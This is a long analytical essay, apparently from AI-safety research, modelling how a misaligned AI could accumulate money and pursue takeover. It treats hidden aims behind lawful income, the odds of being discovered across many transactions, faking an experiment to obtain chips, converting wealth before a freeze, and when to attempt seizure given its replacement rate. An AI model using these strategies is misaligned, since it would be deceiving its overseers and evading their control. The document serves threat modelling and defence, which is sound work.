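Competition could remove human influence step by step, through decisions that each make sense for whoever takes them. Firms replace staff with AI under the competitive pressure that Growiec and Prettner describe. Fewer people train for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes replacing the remaining workers more attractive. Households earn less, so businesses give less weight to what households want. Companies that have grown rich from AI then spend money on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

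In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or government payments while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, the worse outcome, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could happen even while incomes were rising. If incomes grew by 3 per cent a year and energy prices by 8 per cent, a household could buy only 39 per cent as much energy after 20 years.

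Money is very important in this scenario, but no misaligned AI has to earn any. Markets would move resources towards AI-run activities even if no AI were misaligned. The designers' own companies would face the same competition, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI obey its designers would not be enough.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares the governments of such a world with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil. A government that depends on taxes from AI has less reason to look after its citizens, so the paper recommends introducing such a tax before governments lose interest in doing so. It also claims that most people in these oil states live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Saudi and Omani governments share much of the oil income through public jobs and services but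 allow little political opposition. Their citizens are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

The first stage might be hard to see in economic data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone. If the AI shapes what such a team produces, the work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs and earn the wages.

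*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming, often without saying so, that technological progress continues without interruption. The objection is serious because the slower the process, the more elections, recessions and wars happen before it finishes. Any of these might slow AI progress or make voters demand limits. They might also speed it up, as a war could if armies competed to automate.

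### Whether owning capital would protect people

People who did no work could still live on income from land and companies, as in the world Assadi describes. They would be something like a landed aristocracy.

The history of real aristocracies is not encouraging. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries, they had become a minor force in the countries that industrialised, often without a violent revolution. Most of the growth came from factories, railways and other new kinds of capital that they didn't own. They could have invested in these, but it was hard to know which firms would succeed, and many firms needed little outside money because they grew by reinvesting their own profits. Landowners who rented sites to industrialists also didn't know how profitable a factory would be, so they couldn't charge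 enough to capture the gains.

Losses of this kind add up, as they do in the market singularity. If owners lose 1 per cent of their share each time the economy renews its capital, half of it is gone after about 69 renewals. At 10 per cent, this takes about seven. Fast growth shortens the time between renewals, so even a small loss each time could matter if AI renewed the economy's capital every year or two.

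A weakness of this comparison is that the wealth landowners lost went to other people, who could own factories and defend their ownership in court. AI systems can't own anything today, so gains that don't go to existing shareholders would go to founders, managers and other investors. That could greatly increase inequality among people without transferring any wealth to AIs, unless the law gave AIs property rights or people held assets on their behalf.

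AIs could still gain control without ownership. Shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers, who know the business better and care about it more than someone with a small stake in hundreds of companies. If AIs managed most companies and worked much faster than their owners, people might legally own nearly everything but make very few of the decisions.

Other writers expect ownership and law to remain effective. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the A-corp, a type of company for AI agents. It responds to the objection that A-corps would hasten disempowerment by arguing that the profits from automation will go somewhere regardless of the law, that governments can redistribute them to people who lose their jobs, and that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

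Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting is effective partly because governments need the voters for other things. A government that ignored an election today would need the cooperation of many officials, police officers and soldiers, some of whom might refuse. If AIs did those jobs and obeyed whoever was in office, ignoring the result would be much easier. The case for relying on law therefore seems strong while people still staff the state, and weaker afterwards.

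### When an early lead lasts

A world with many owners might not stay that way if the leader in AI kept pulling further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower's own policies can't restore the balance.

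A lead can help the leader get further ahead in several ways. Better AI can speed up AI research. Wider use can produce data that improves the AI, which leads to still wider use. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford.

When hardware is plentiful, the loop between use and improvement makes the gap grow if

*βρ* > *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>

Here, *β* measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, and *ρ* measures how strongly better AI increases its use. The other two terms are the rates at which the follower would otherwise catch up in technology and in use. In one of Sytsma's examples, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and both catch-up rates are 0.2. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly. In another example, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and both catch-up rates are 0.25. The left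 side is then 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, so the lead fades.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different parameter values. In about 21 per cent of the runs, the blocs moved back towards equality. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average by the end. When capital moved quickly to the more productive bloc, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent, but the share that moved back towards equality stayed near 20 per cent.

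These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the values at random from wide ranges. Better AI speeds up its own improvement in five-eighths of the range used for that effect. About 2,500 runs fell in that part of the range, and 1,942 of them reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did. The results therefore mostly confirm that lasting dominance depends on whether AI research can accelerate itself, which can't be determined from the model.

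The study is more informative about what a follower could do. Sytsma tested policies that began once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest one restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its investment in new hardware.

| Policy at its strongest | Hundredfold gap avoided when AI speeds up its own progress | Hundredfold gap avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the leader's chips and hardware investment | 12% | 93% |
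| Limiting how widely other countries use the leader's AI | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped in most cases, especially when AI was speeding up its own progress. Even then, the strongest policy worked only about a quarter of the time.

The model assumes that AI does what its owners want, so it doesn't directly apply to misaligned systems. The leading bloc would still contain many firms and people trading with one another, so money would remain useful there. But money from the follower's economy would buy much less. If both blocs spent the same fraction of their income competing for the same chips, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income would get about 1 per cent of them. A misaligned AI that had built up its savings in the follower's economy would be outbid, however well it had invested there.

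### Saving for a share of AI labour

If wealth will decide who controls AI, everyone has a reason to accumulate it beforehand. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. On that date, each household receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to its wealth raised to a power *λ*. A household that is 10 per cent richer than another gets 10 per cent more AI labour if *λ* is 1, and 46 per cent more if *λ* is 4.

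With *λ* at 1, one-year interest rates start at about 10 or 16 per cent, depending on whose forecast of AI progress the households believe. Without the competition for AI labour, they would be about 3 per cent. Rates are higher with competition because only productive capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so lenders want compensation for giving up the chance to buy capital.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each household saves more to get ahead, but the others do the same, so nobody's share changes and everyone consumes less. Households start by saving around 80 per cent of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. Fixing the total amount of AI labour in the model exaggerates the rivalry, since real companies could build more chips. The model also assumes that every household has the same wealth and beliefs, although most people probably expect nothing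 like this to happen.

A misaligned AI that expected such a division would have the same reason to save, and it would do better to own data centres or shares than to keep cash. Its wealth would help much less if governments gave everyone an equal share of AI labour. If one developer kept all the AI labour, no one else could buy any with their savings. In both cases, *λ* is effectively zero, and there is no incentive to save for a larger share.

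### Signs of which world is coming

The length of a lead at the frontier is one of the easier things to measure. For each test of ability, researchers could record when one developer first reaches a given score and when an independent rival matches it. If rivals usually catch up within a few months and the leader keeps changing, AI power is likely to stay divided. One dominant system becomes more plausible if the delay grows from three months to a year while the same company stays in front. Sytsma assumes head starts of three months to two years, so those figures can't replace these measurements.

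Public test results could be misleading. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use may be further ahead than outsiders know, and a test no longer shows which model is best once several score close to 100 per cent. To compare models reliably, evaluators would need access to unreleased models and a supply of harder tests.

The length of a lead also matters less than whether it is growing. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast companies and countries put AI to use, how much of their income they spend on hardware, and how much the use of AI improves it. If two developers had equal numbers of chips but the one with more customers improved its models faster, that would be evidence that the lead was self-reinforcing.

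If twenty companies all ran most of their operations on the same model, one misaligned model could control a large part of the economy, so the number of companies could be falsely reassuring. It would be better to count the independently developed models that do important work, and to test whether those models collude when they have the chance.

One way to check whether money would still be useful to an AI is to monitor the market for compute. Someone could regularly ask how many unconnected sellers would fill an order for a thousand chips, and whether a customer refused by one seller could buy from another. If the number of sellers fell from dozens to one or two, those sellers could block any AI from buying compute.

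Gradual disempowerment would show up in other measures, perhaps while many companies still competed. Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a fall to 40 per cent would be a striking change. If households made up the loss through dividends and government payments, and governments still changed course when voters objected, the case for relying on ownership and law would look stronger. If consumer spending fell too, and companies made a growing share of their sales to AI-run businesses, events would be following the path Kulveit and colleagues describe.

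## Hidden or open action, lawful or illegal income

In a world with many owners, an AI can take its money from one seller to another only if the new seller doesn't know or doesn't care what the money is for. A misaligned AI therefore often has reason to keep its aims secret. It can do so and still earn all its money lawfully, though people tend to assume that an AI with secret aims would get its money by crime. An AI can also commit crimes while being open about what it wants.

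### Four combinations

| | Lawful income | Illegal income |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | An AI runs a profitable translation business and saves the profits for a takeover that nobody suspects | An AI works as an obedient office assistant and secretly steals from its employer's customers |
| Open aims | An AI tells everyone that it wants a data centre free of human control, and sells its work to pay for one | An AI announces that it will keep a city's computers switched off until the city pays |

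Banks and police would probably struggle most with an AI that hides its aims and earns its money lawfully, because they mostly look for money that comes from crime. Laws against financing terrorism cover lawfully earned money, but investigators can use them only once they suspect what the money is for.

North Korea already does something similar with salaries. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the North Korean government has reportedly had thousands of people take remote IT jobs, and their earnings help fund its weapons programme. The scheme is illegal because the workers deceive their employers about who they are, but the employers presumably get some work for their money, and the payments look like any other salary. The FBI identified dozens of the companies through complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It also found that some workers used their access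 to take confidential data.

An AI that is open about its aims can trade only with people who aren't frightened by them. The AIs that Barnett and Assadi imagine could trade openly if the law let them keep what they earned. Open extortion seems to pay much worse. In 2025 the FBI received more than 3,600 complaints about ransomware, which blocks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Reported losses came to about $32 million, or roughly $9,000 per complaint. The true losses are higher, because the figure usually leaves out lost business and some victims don't report a loss.

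An AI could also combine lawful and illegal income, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. But an investigation of the scams could also lead investigators to the lawful business.

### What internet crime brings in

The FBI received about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Fraud made up 85 per cent of the losses. Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion, and fraud involving business email cost $3 billion. More than half of the total losses involved cryptocurrency.

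Many victims never report their losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that the real losses were $148.2 billion, more than seven times the reported sum. The estimate starts from the FBI's data and seems to multiply every category by about seven, so it depends heavily on one assumption about how many victims don't report.

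AI played a part in 22,364 of the complaints, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the average for all internet crime. Criminals may use AI mainly for types of fraud that already brought in large sums, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI makes crime twice as profitable. The figures are also weak evidence about AI systems acting for themselves, since human criminals presumably kept most of the money.

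All these criminals share the total, so even a very successful AI would get only a small part of it. If it took 1 per cent of the reported fraud losses, it would make $177 million a year, enough to rent about 6,700 H100s at $3 an hour each. But the average fraud loss is about $39,000, so more than 4,500 of its victims would have complained to the FBI.

The FBI's cryptocurrency figure covers losses by individuals, so it leaves out theft from cryptocurrency platforms (Tom's Hardware, 2026). There is no comparable official total for the platforms. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that thefts reached $3.4 billion in 2025, and three thefts accounted for 69 per cent of the losses, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Thefts Reached $3.4 Billion in 2025* (2025). The largest, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit according to Fortune (2025),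 or $1.5 billion according to PYMNTS.

TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counted 207 crypto thefts in the first half of 2026, up from 83 in the same months of 2025, but total losses fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. TRM links two of the thefts, worth $577 million together, to North Korea. The median theft brought in only about $219,000, enough to run eight H100s for a year. An AI that wanted $100 million would need more than 450 thefts of that size, over twice as many as TRM counted worldwide in six months. Like Chainalysis, TRM sells tracing services and benefits from publicity about theft, but neither company has an obvious reason to understate the size of the typical theft.

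So an AI could hardly get rich from ordinary thefts. It would need to carry out one of the few enormous ones. A state was allegedly behind the three largest mentioned here. In Anthropic's smart-contract study, too, the agents got most of their recent takings from a single contract.

### How much of the money criminals lose again

Victims sometimes get the authorities to act before the money is gone. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze suspicious payments handled 3,900 cases in which criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million (58 per cent). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61 per cent for payments to accounts inside the US. Subtracting the domestic payments from the total leaves a rate of about 52 per cent for payments abroad, so sending money across a border didn't help the criminals much in these cases.

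However, the team handles only a small minority of complaints, and it depends on victims reporting quickly. The $679 million was about 3 per cent of all the losses reported to the FBI that year. Many victims can't report a fraud quickly because they don't know about it. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78 per cent of them didn't know they were being cheated.

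Criminals can also lose money years after they get it. In October 2025, the US government filed a claim to 127,271 bitcoin already in its custody, then worth about $15 billion. The Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls this the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. The indictment alleges that the chairman ran scam compounds behind a business group with companies in more than 30 countries, and that he and his top executives bribed officials for protection. No court had convicted him when the department announced the charges.

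Holding the private keys might not be enough to protect an AI's fortune. The chairman allegedly held the keys to the bitcoin himself, but the government still got the coins. The group had operated since about 2015, so money and political influence may have protected it for years, but they did not protect the money in the end. At $3 an hour each, $15 billion would rent about 570,000 H100s for a year.

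The table compares illegal income with the lawful kinds discussed earlier.

| Source of income | Recent size | What limits it | Speed | How the AI could lose the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | $17.7 billion reported to the FBI in 2025, shared among all offenders | The number of victims and their savings | Days to months per victim | Victims complain and banks freeze the payments |
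| Cryptocurrency theft | $3.4 billion in 2025; $972 million in the first half of 2026 | Few targets hold enough for an enormous theft | Very fast | Investigators trace the coins, and issuers or governments take them |
| Freelance work | About $100 per attempt before costs, at Fable 5's success rate | Competition from other AIs | Slow at first | Clients refuse to pay or platforms close the account |
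| Trading | Small and uncertain for current models | The number of profitable trades | Slow from a small start | Bad trades, or an exchange that cancels good ones |
| A large lawful company | Run-rate revenue of $81 billion at Anthropic in October 2026 | Customer demand and access to capital | Years | The legal owners, courts or regulators take control |

A member of the reading group in *Superintelligence 8* thought that an AI might make billions of dollars by trading, but would then have to buy and run companies to get richer. That seems plausible, and running companies would make the AI much more visible. Lawful business can bring in the most money. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was nearly four times all the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Crime is attractive mainly to an AI that needs a moderate sum soon and has nobody to sign contracts for it.

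### Companies run by software

A lawful business needs an owner the law recognises, and a human owner could legally keep the AI's savings. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether a company could operate without a human owner.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, started the debate in 2014 with an argument about the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of US company whose members can write most of its internal rules. A founder could set up an LLC, make its rules require it to do whatever a piece of software decided, and then withdraw. The software would still not be a legal person, but the company would be, so it could own property, make contracts and sue with no human in charge. Bayern was largely arguing that existing law might already give software most of the practical abilities of a person, without any legislature deciding that it should.

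Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, rejected this reading of the law in 2018. Legislatures wrote these statutes for companies that have members, and many provide for winding up a company that has had no members for some time. Scherer thought courts would not let a founder use such a gap to create something the legislature had never considered. Bayern replied that courts usually enforce the rules a company has adopted, and that a strange result is not necessarily illegal. No court seems to have settled the matter.

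Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In a 2018 article, he predicted that companies controlled only by algorithms would do best in crime and terrorism, where the lack of a human to punish would give them the greatest advantage over competitors. He also doubted that governments could stop them. US authorities often don't know who controls a company, so they couldn't tell which companies were run by software. And because states and countries compete for registration fees, a company banned in one place could move to another.

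The last point is weaker for a company with physical property. It can change its registration in an afternoon, but local courts can still seize its data centre. Fines would also deter a software-run company with a lot to lose more easily than LoPucki's argument suggests. He seems to be right about companies that the software can abandon with little loss, since it could start another.

A company without members would appeal to a misaligned AI mainly because no human would have a claim to its savings. But the company would also have no human to reassure a suspicious bank or defend it in court. An AI might therefore prefer an ordinary company with a trusting owner who never looked closely at the accounts.

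### How small risks of discovery add up

An AI with hidden aims takes some risk every time it deals with someone. Suppose each transaction has a chance *p* of exposing the AI, and that one transaction doesn't affect the next. Over *n* transactions, the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each transaction carries a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery, the AI's chance of completing a thousand transactions undiscovered is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of being discovered is therefore about 63 per cent.

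| Chance of discovery per transaction | Over 10 | Over 100 | Over 1,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A thousand transactions is not many. A shop with forty sales a day gets there in 25 days.

An AI trying to avoid exposure can be better off making a few large transactions than many small ones. Suppose it wants $10 million and could get it in a thousand payments of $10,000 or ten payments of $1 million. If each small payment has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, the ten large payments are safer if each has less than a 9.5 per cent chance. But people look harder at large sums. The payments that the FBI's freezing team dealt with averaged about $298,000, about fourteen times the average loss in all complaints. And if one of the ten payments fails, the AI loses a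 tenth of the money, even if nobody traces the payment to it.

The calculation also favours lawful income. Fraud creates a victim who may go to the police, whereas a customer who got what they paid for has no reason to. If lawful sales exposed the AI only once in 100,000 times, it could make 10,000 of them with a 10 per cent chance of discovery. If each fraud carried a 0.1 per cent chance of exposure, the AI would reach the same risk after about a hundred. It would still have to spend the money, and ordering equipment that a translation business has no use for would look just as suspicious if the income were lawful.

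Sometimes the safest choice for a misaligned AI is to avoid money altogether. A system that works for an AI developer and wants a thousand chips for a month could try to earn about $2 million in secret, which might take hundreds of payments. It could instead make up an experiment and ask a manager for the chips. Even if that one request had a 20 per cent chance of exposing the system, asking would be much less risky than making a thousand payments that each had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it. So an AI that can get what it needs in one or two steps has little reason to start a secret business, unless it will need many different things later.

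The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and they probably aren't. They might all depend on whether investigators have a method that works against this particular AI. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they have one, and that with it each transaction has a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing the AI. Without it, they can't detect the AI. The average risk per transaction is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of discovery over a thousand transactions falls from 63 to 43 per cent.

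Earlier transactions can also make later ones riskier. In March 2025, a property buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, which the bank froze after a complaint. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. According to the FBI, the bank already knew about the account, so it checked the payment with the city's bank, which recalled the money. An AI that kept using the same accounts or companies would face a similar problem. Spreading the work across many copies of itself wouldn't necessarily help, because a developer that caught one copy could check the others for the same aims.

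However, people may discover a transaction without discovering what the AI is trying to do. A bank that blocks a payment may believe it has stopped an ordinary fraudster. People may also find out too late. OpenAI took three months to discover that one of its research models had taken test tokens from someone else's account, and an AI that needed only a month of computing would have finished by then.

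### What money is worth once the conflict is open

If people learn that an AI is trying to take over, banks and sellers can make its money useless even if no one has found the AI.

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half of the total. Russia had built up these reserves over many years, partly to protect itself in a crisis. It still legally owned the frozen reserves, but most of them were claims on foreign governments and banks, which stopped honouring them. Many foreign companies also stopped selling to Russia, including some that the sanctions didn't oblige to leave.

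Stablecoin issuers have also frozen tokens on a large scale. Habertürk's *Tether 550 milyon dolarlık USDT'yi dondurdu* (2026) reports that Tether helped freeze about $550 million in its tokens that year at addresses linked to Iran, including more than $130 million at addresses linked to Iran's central bank. Tether says it has helped freeze over $4.9 billion in total. An AI could expect to be a higher-priority target than most of the people whose tokens Tether has frozen.

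Governments and exchanges can also close whole markets. A member of the *Superintelligence 8* reading group expected the world to shut its stock markets before it let one AI own everything, and then to go back to paper trading, with buyers signing for shares in person. The New York Stock Exchange closed for about four months when the First World War began in 1914. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades after the price rose wildly in a single morning, and traders who had made a fortune lost it. Both cases suggest that people who run markets will suspend the normal rules when they think the alternative is worse.

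But closing a market hurts everyone who uses it, so people would hesitate unless they were fairly sure of the danger. They would also have to recognise that a single actor was behind the trades. Another member of the reading group worried about an AI that was better than the whole world at finance or war and worked within an accepted institution such as a hedge fund or an army. People might not be able to stop it in time, because its gains would look like the institution's success.

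A freeze also leaves gaps when some countries don't join it. Russia kept selling oil, much of it to China and India, and kept fighting. An AI in conflict with a few governments might likewise find others willing to trade with it. An AI that openly threatened everyone would have far fewer trading partners, though some people might still deal with it out of fear or because they thought it would win.

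### Wealth that a freeze can't reach

Those who think money could be decisive reply that a sensible AI would by then have turned most of its money into chips, energy supplies or allies. Russia's experience partly supports this. The freeze didn't reach the gold in Russia's own vaults or undo what the country had already spent on tanks and arms factories.

North Korea may be a better example. Chainalysis estimates, according to PYMNTS, that North Korean hackers have stolen a total of $6.75 billion in cryptocurrency. If some of that money paid for weapons, freezing the remaining coins wouldn't take the weapons away. But North Korea has a territory and an army to guard what it buys, which an AI without a state behind it would lack.

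If the AI converts its money into other assets, how secure they are depends on what it buys. Rented chips are almost as easy to lose as money, because the provider can switch them off. Chips in the AI's own building will keep working after a bank closes the AI's accounts, but only while someone supplies electricity, so the AI would also need its own power station and fuel. Governments can still seize all of this, but they would have to find the building and send people to take it. That is slower than instructing a bank, so it gives the AI some time to use what it has.

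Allies' loyalty is harder to judge. People who work for wages may leave when the wages stop, and some will leave sooner when they learn who they have been working for. Allies who have committed crimes for the AI, or who expect to share in its victory, have more reason to stay, as do companies and officials who would suffer if it fell. Past payments could therefore keep helping the AI after it could no longer pay anyone, but it couldn't be sure how many of its allies would remain.

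An AI that expects a freeze also has to decide when to turn its money into physical assets. Suppose its savings grow by 30 per cent a year, and it could instead buy equipment that keeps its value. Waiting a year gives it more on average only if the chance of losing everything to a freeze in that year is below about 23 per cent, so a higher risk is a reason to buy earlier. But buying could also trigger a freeze, because a translation business that suddenly buys a power station and a warehouse full of chips will attract attention.

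## How patient and how ambitious the AI's goals are

An AI that saves money gives up something now to have more later, so saving suits only goals that can wait. A model with ten minutes to finish a coding task might work better with extra chips, but it has no reason to seek them if that would take an hour, and no reason to build up savings.

According to Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an AI would rationally try to take over the world only if it cares about results far enough ahead that it has time both to gain power and to use it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, considers this condition a weak point in the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover, which often assume an AI that cares about the entire future.

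In a later essay, Carlsmith says he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that plan over unlimited periods. Some jobs do need a long view, such as helping a company grow for five years or managing retirement savings. Training might also produce a longer view than anybody intended, as when an AI that learned to avoid harm comes to care about harm in the distant future. One reader objected that people will want AIs to compare different periods flexibly, because an owner would want to know if an assistant could make much more money in 13 months than in 12.

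### When waiting stops paying

Suppose an AI can make one attempt to seize power, and its chance of success grows at a rate *g* while it waits. The AI discounts later gains at a rate *r*. Its developer replaces or retrains it at a rate *m*, and people discover it at a rate *h*. Waiting pays while

*g* > *r* + *m* + *h*

If the AI waits a short time of *t* years, its chance of success rises by a proportion of about *gt*. But the prize loses a fraction of about *rt* of its value to the AI, and there is a chance of about *mt* + *ht* that the AI never gets to make its attempt.

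If the chance of success grows by 30 per cent a year and the other rates are 5 per cent for discounting, 5 for replacement and 10 for discovery, the costs of waiting add up to 20 per cent. The AI should wait. If replacement rises to 100 per cent a year, the costs come to 115 per cent, and waiting no longer pays. (A rate of 100 per cent means one replacement a year on average, so the AI has a 37 per cent chance of lasting the year.)

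The AI's chance of success can't grow by 30 per cent a year for long, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent and its growth rate falls in proportion to the gap left below 100 per cent. With the original discount rate and risks of discovery and replacement, the AI should act when its chance reaches 40 per cent, after a little over five years. A perfectly patient AI, with a discount rate of zero, would wait until its chance reached 55 per cent, which takes about seven years. Even that AI wouldn't wait until it was sure of winning, because it would still face those risks.

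Savings help the AI to the extent that they raise *g*. If its chance of success is proportional to its wealth, wealth growth of 30 per cent a year is enough in the first example. If doubling the chance takes four times the wealth, wealth has to grow about twice as fast.

The rule leaves out the AI's losses from a conflict, which are a reason to wait longer. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning everything and would lose 5 per cent of everything in a conflict. Its net gain is 5 points, so if its chance rises by 3 points, the gain grows by 60 per cent. The rule also covers only when to act, and seizure still has to be better than the lawful option.

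### Replacement as a deadline

The second example is more realistic because AI companies now replace their models so often. Epoch AI puts the median time before the leading model changes at about seven weeks. If an AI could expect to last only that long, its replacement rate would be about 517 per cent a year.

| Situation | Discounting | Replacement | Discovery | Total | How fast the chance of success must double for waiting to pay |
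|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that people rarely replace | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Every 3.5 years |
| Replacement once a year on average | 5% | 100% | 10% | 115% | Every 7 months |
| Replacement at the rate the lead changes | 5% | 517% | 10% | 532% | Just under every 7 weeks |

The last row is too pessimistic for most models, because developers usually keep running an older model for months after a better one appears. But even the middle row requires very fast growth, and a model with fixed weights doesn't become more capable by waiting. A developer couldn't retire an escaped copy, but newer models and better defences might reduce the copy's chance of success every month, so it might have no reason to wait either.

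The pace of model releases doesn't seem to be slowing. Zvi's blog post *AI #196*, written for Thanksgiving 2026, mentions two new OpenAI models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google's new Gemini Neon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress also might not mean more frequent replacement, since developers could release larger improvements at the same intervals.

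An AI facing such a deadline could act early with poor odds, give up, or leave its resources to a successor. Saving for years makes sense only if the AI leaves the money to a successor that would use it as the AI wanted.

### Whether successors would share its goals

Let *q* be the chance that a successor has the same goals and can take over the AI's savings and plans. The AI's effective replacement rate is then *m*(1 − *q*). With replacement at 100 per cent a year and the other figures from the first example, the AI does better by waiting if *q* is above 85 per cent. If it is replaced as often as the lead changes, *q* would have to be above 97 per cent, because small differences between models would add up over several replacements a year.

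Karnofsky thought shared goals were reasonably likely among systems trained in very similar ways, and successive models from one company often are. A model that helps to train its successor might also try to pass its goals on. But developers change their training partly to remove behaviour they dislike. The lead also moves between companies, so the next leading model may come from a rival with different data and methods. Even a successor with the same goals would need to learn that the savings exist and how to access them.

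*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a memo that deliberately overstates its case to provoke disagreement, proposes making different generations of AIs less likely to share goals if they turn out misaligned. Developers would do this by varying such things as the order of the training data. The memo acknowledges that this might not be easy, because the job an AI learns to do may largely determine its goals. For example, a personal assistant may end up wanting to help its user however its developer orders the data.

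The memo also argues that a roughly human-level AI would have more reason to trust people than to trust an unknown future AI. People can make promises it can read now, whereas a future AI hasn't promised anything and might not care about returning a favor. The argument is weaker for more capable systems that exist at the same time, because they could communicate secretly and might find ways to prove that they would keep a bargain.

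### Carlsmith's factors

An AI that can wait still needs a reason to want power. Carlsmith divides the decision whether to seek power into five factors, which he illustrates with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. The last column adds what money could change for an AI.

| Factor | For the employee | What money could change for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the best alternative | How much she likes her job and salary | A secure lawful income makes the alternative better |
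| Ambition | How much she wants $10 million that she could spend only on the run | Not much, since this depends mainly on its goals |
| Inhibition | How much she minds lying and stealing | It could buy things that it would otherwise have to steal |
| Chance of success | About even | It could buy chips, labour and allies |
| Aversion to failure | How much she fears getting caught | Hidden savings might survive a failed attempt |

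Money can therefore make an attempt to gain power either less or more attractive. An AI that keeps its income only while it behaves well has something to lose by trying. Secret savings, by contrast, improve an AI's odds of success and may soften the consequences of failure.

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose the employee values the stolen money at 10, her dislike of stealing at −2, failure at −6 and her present job at 4. A theft with a 50 per cent chance of success is worth half of 8 minus half of 6, which is 1. That is less than the value of her job, so she doesn't steal. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 71 per cent. If she expected to lose the job anyway and valued it at zero, the threshold would fall to about 43 per cent. If she also valued failure at zero, she would steal given any chance of success. A model that expects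 its developer to retrain it whatever it does may be close to this last case.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoid this calculation by assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. An AI that is almost certain to succeed needn't worry about failure. If it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. Even slight ambition is then enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so.

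But an AI that needs money is usually not in that position. It has to save because its chance of success is still low, so what it does could depend on how much it fears failure and how satisfied it is with lawful work.

### How much would be enough

Suppose an AI can either have 1 per cent of the world's resources for certain or take a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them. Its choice depends on how much more it values having all of them than having 1 per cent. In the table, having all of them is worth 1, and the AI gets nothing if the gamble fails.

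| Kind of goal | Value of a sure 1% | Value of the gamble | Sure share that would equal the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: twice the resources are twice as good | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Diminishing: four times the resources are twice as good | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Satisfied by 0.1%, and linear up to that point | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.02% |

The AI with the linear goal should gamble, because the gamble is worth twenty times as much to it as the sure share. The AI that would be satisfied with 0.1 per cent should take the sure share, which gives it everything it wants. At these odds, an AI with moderately diminishing returns should still gamble.

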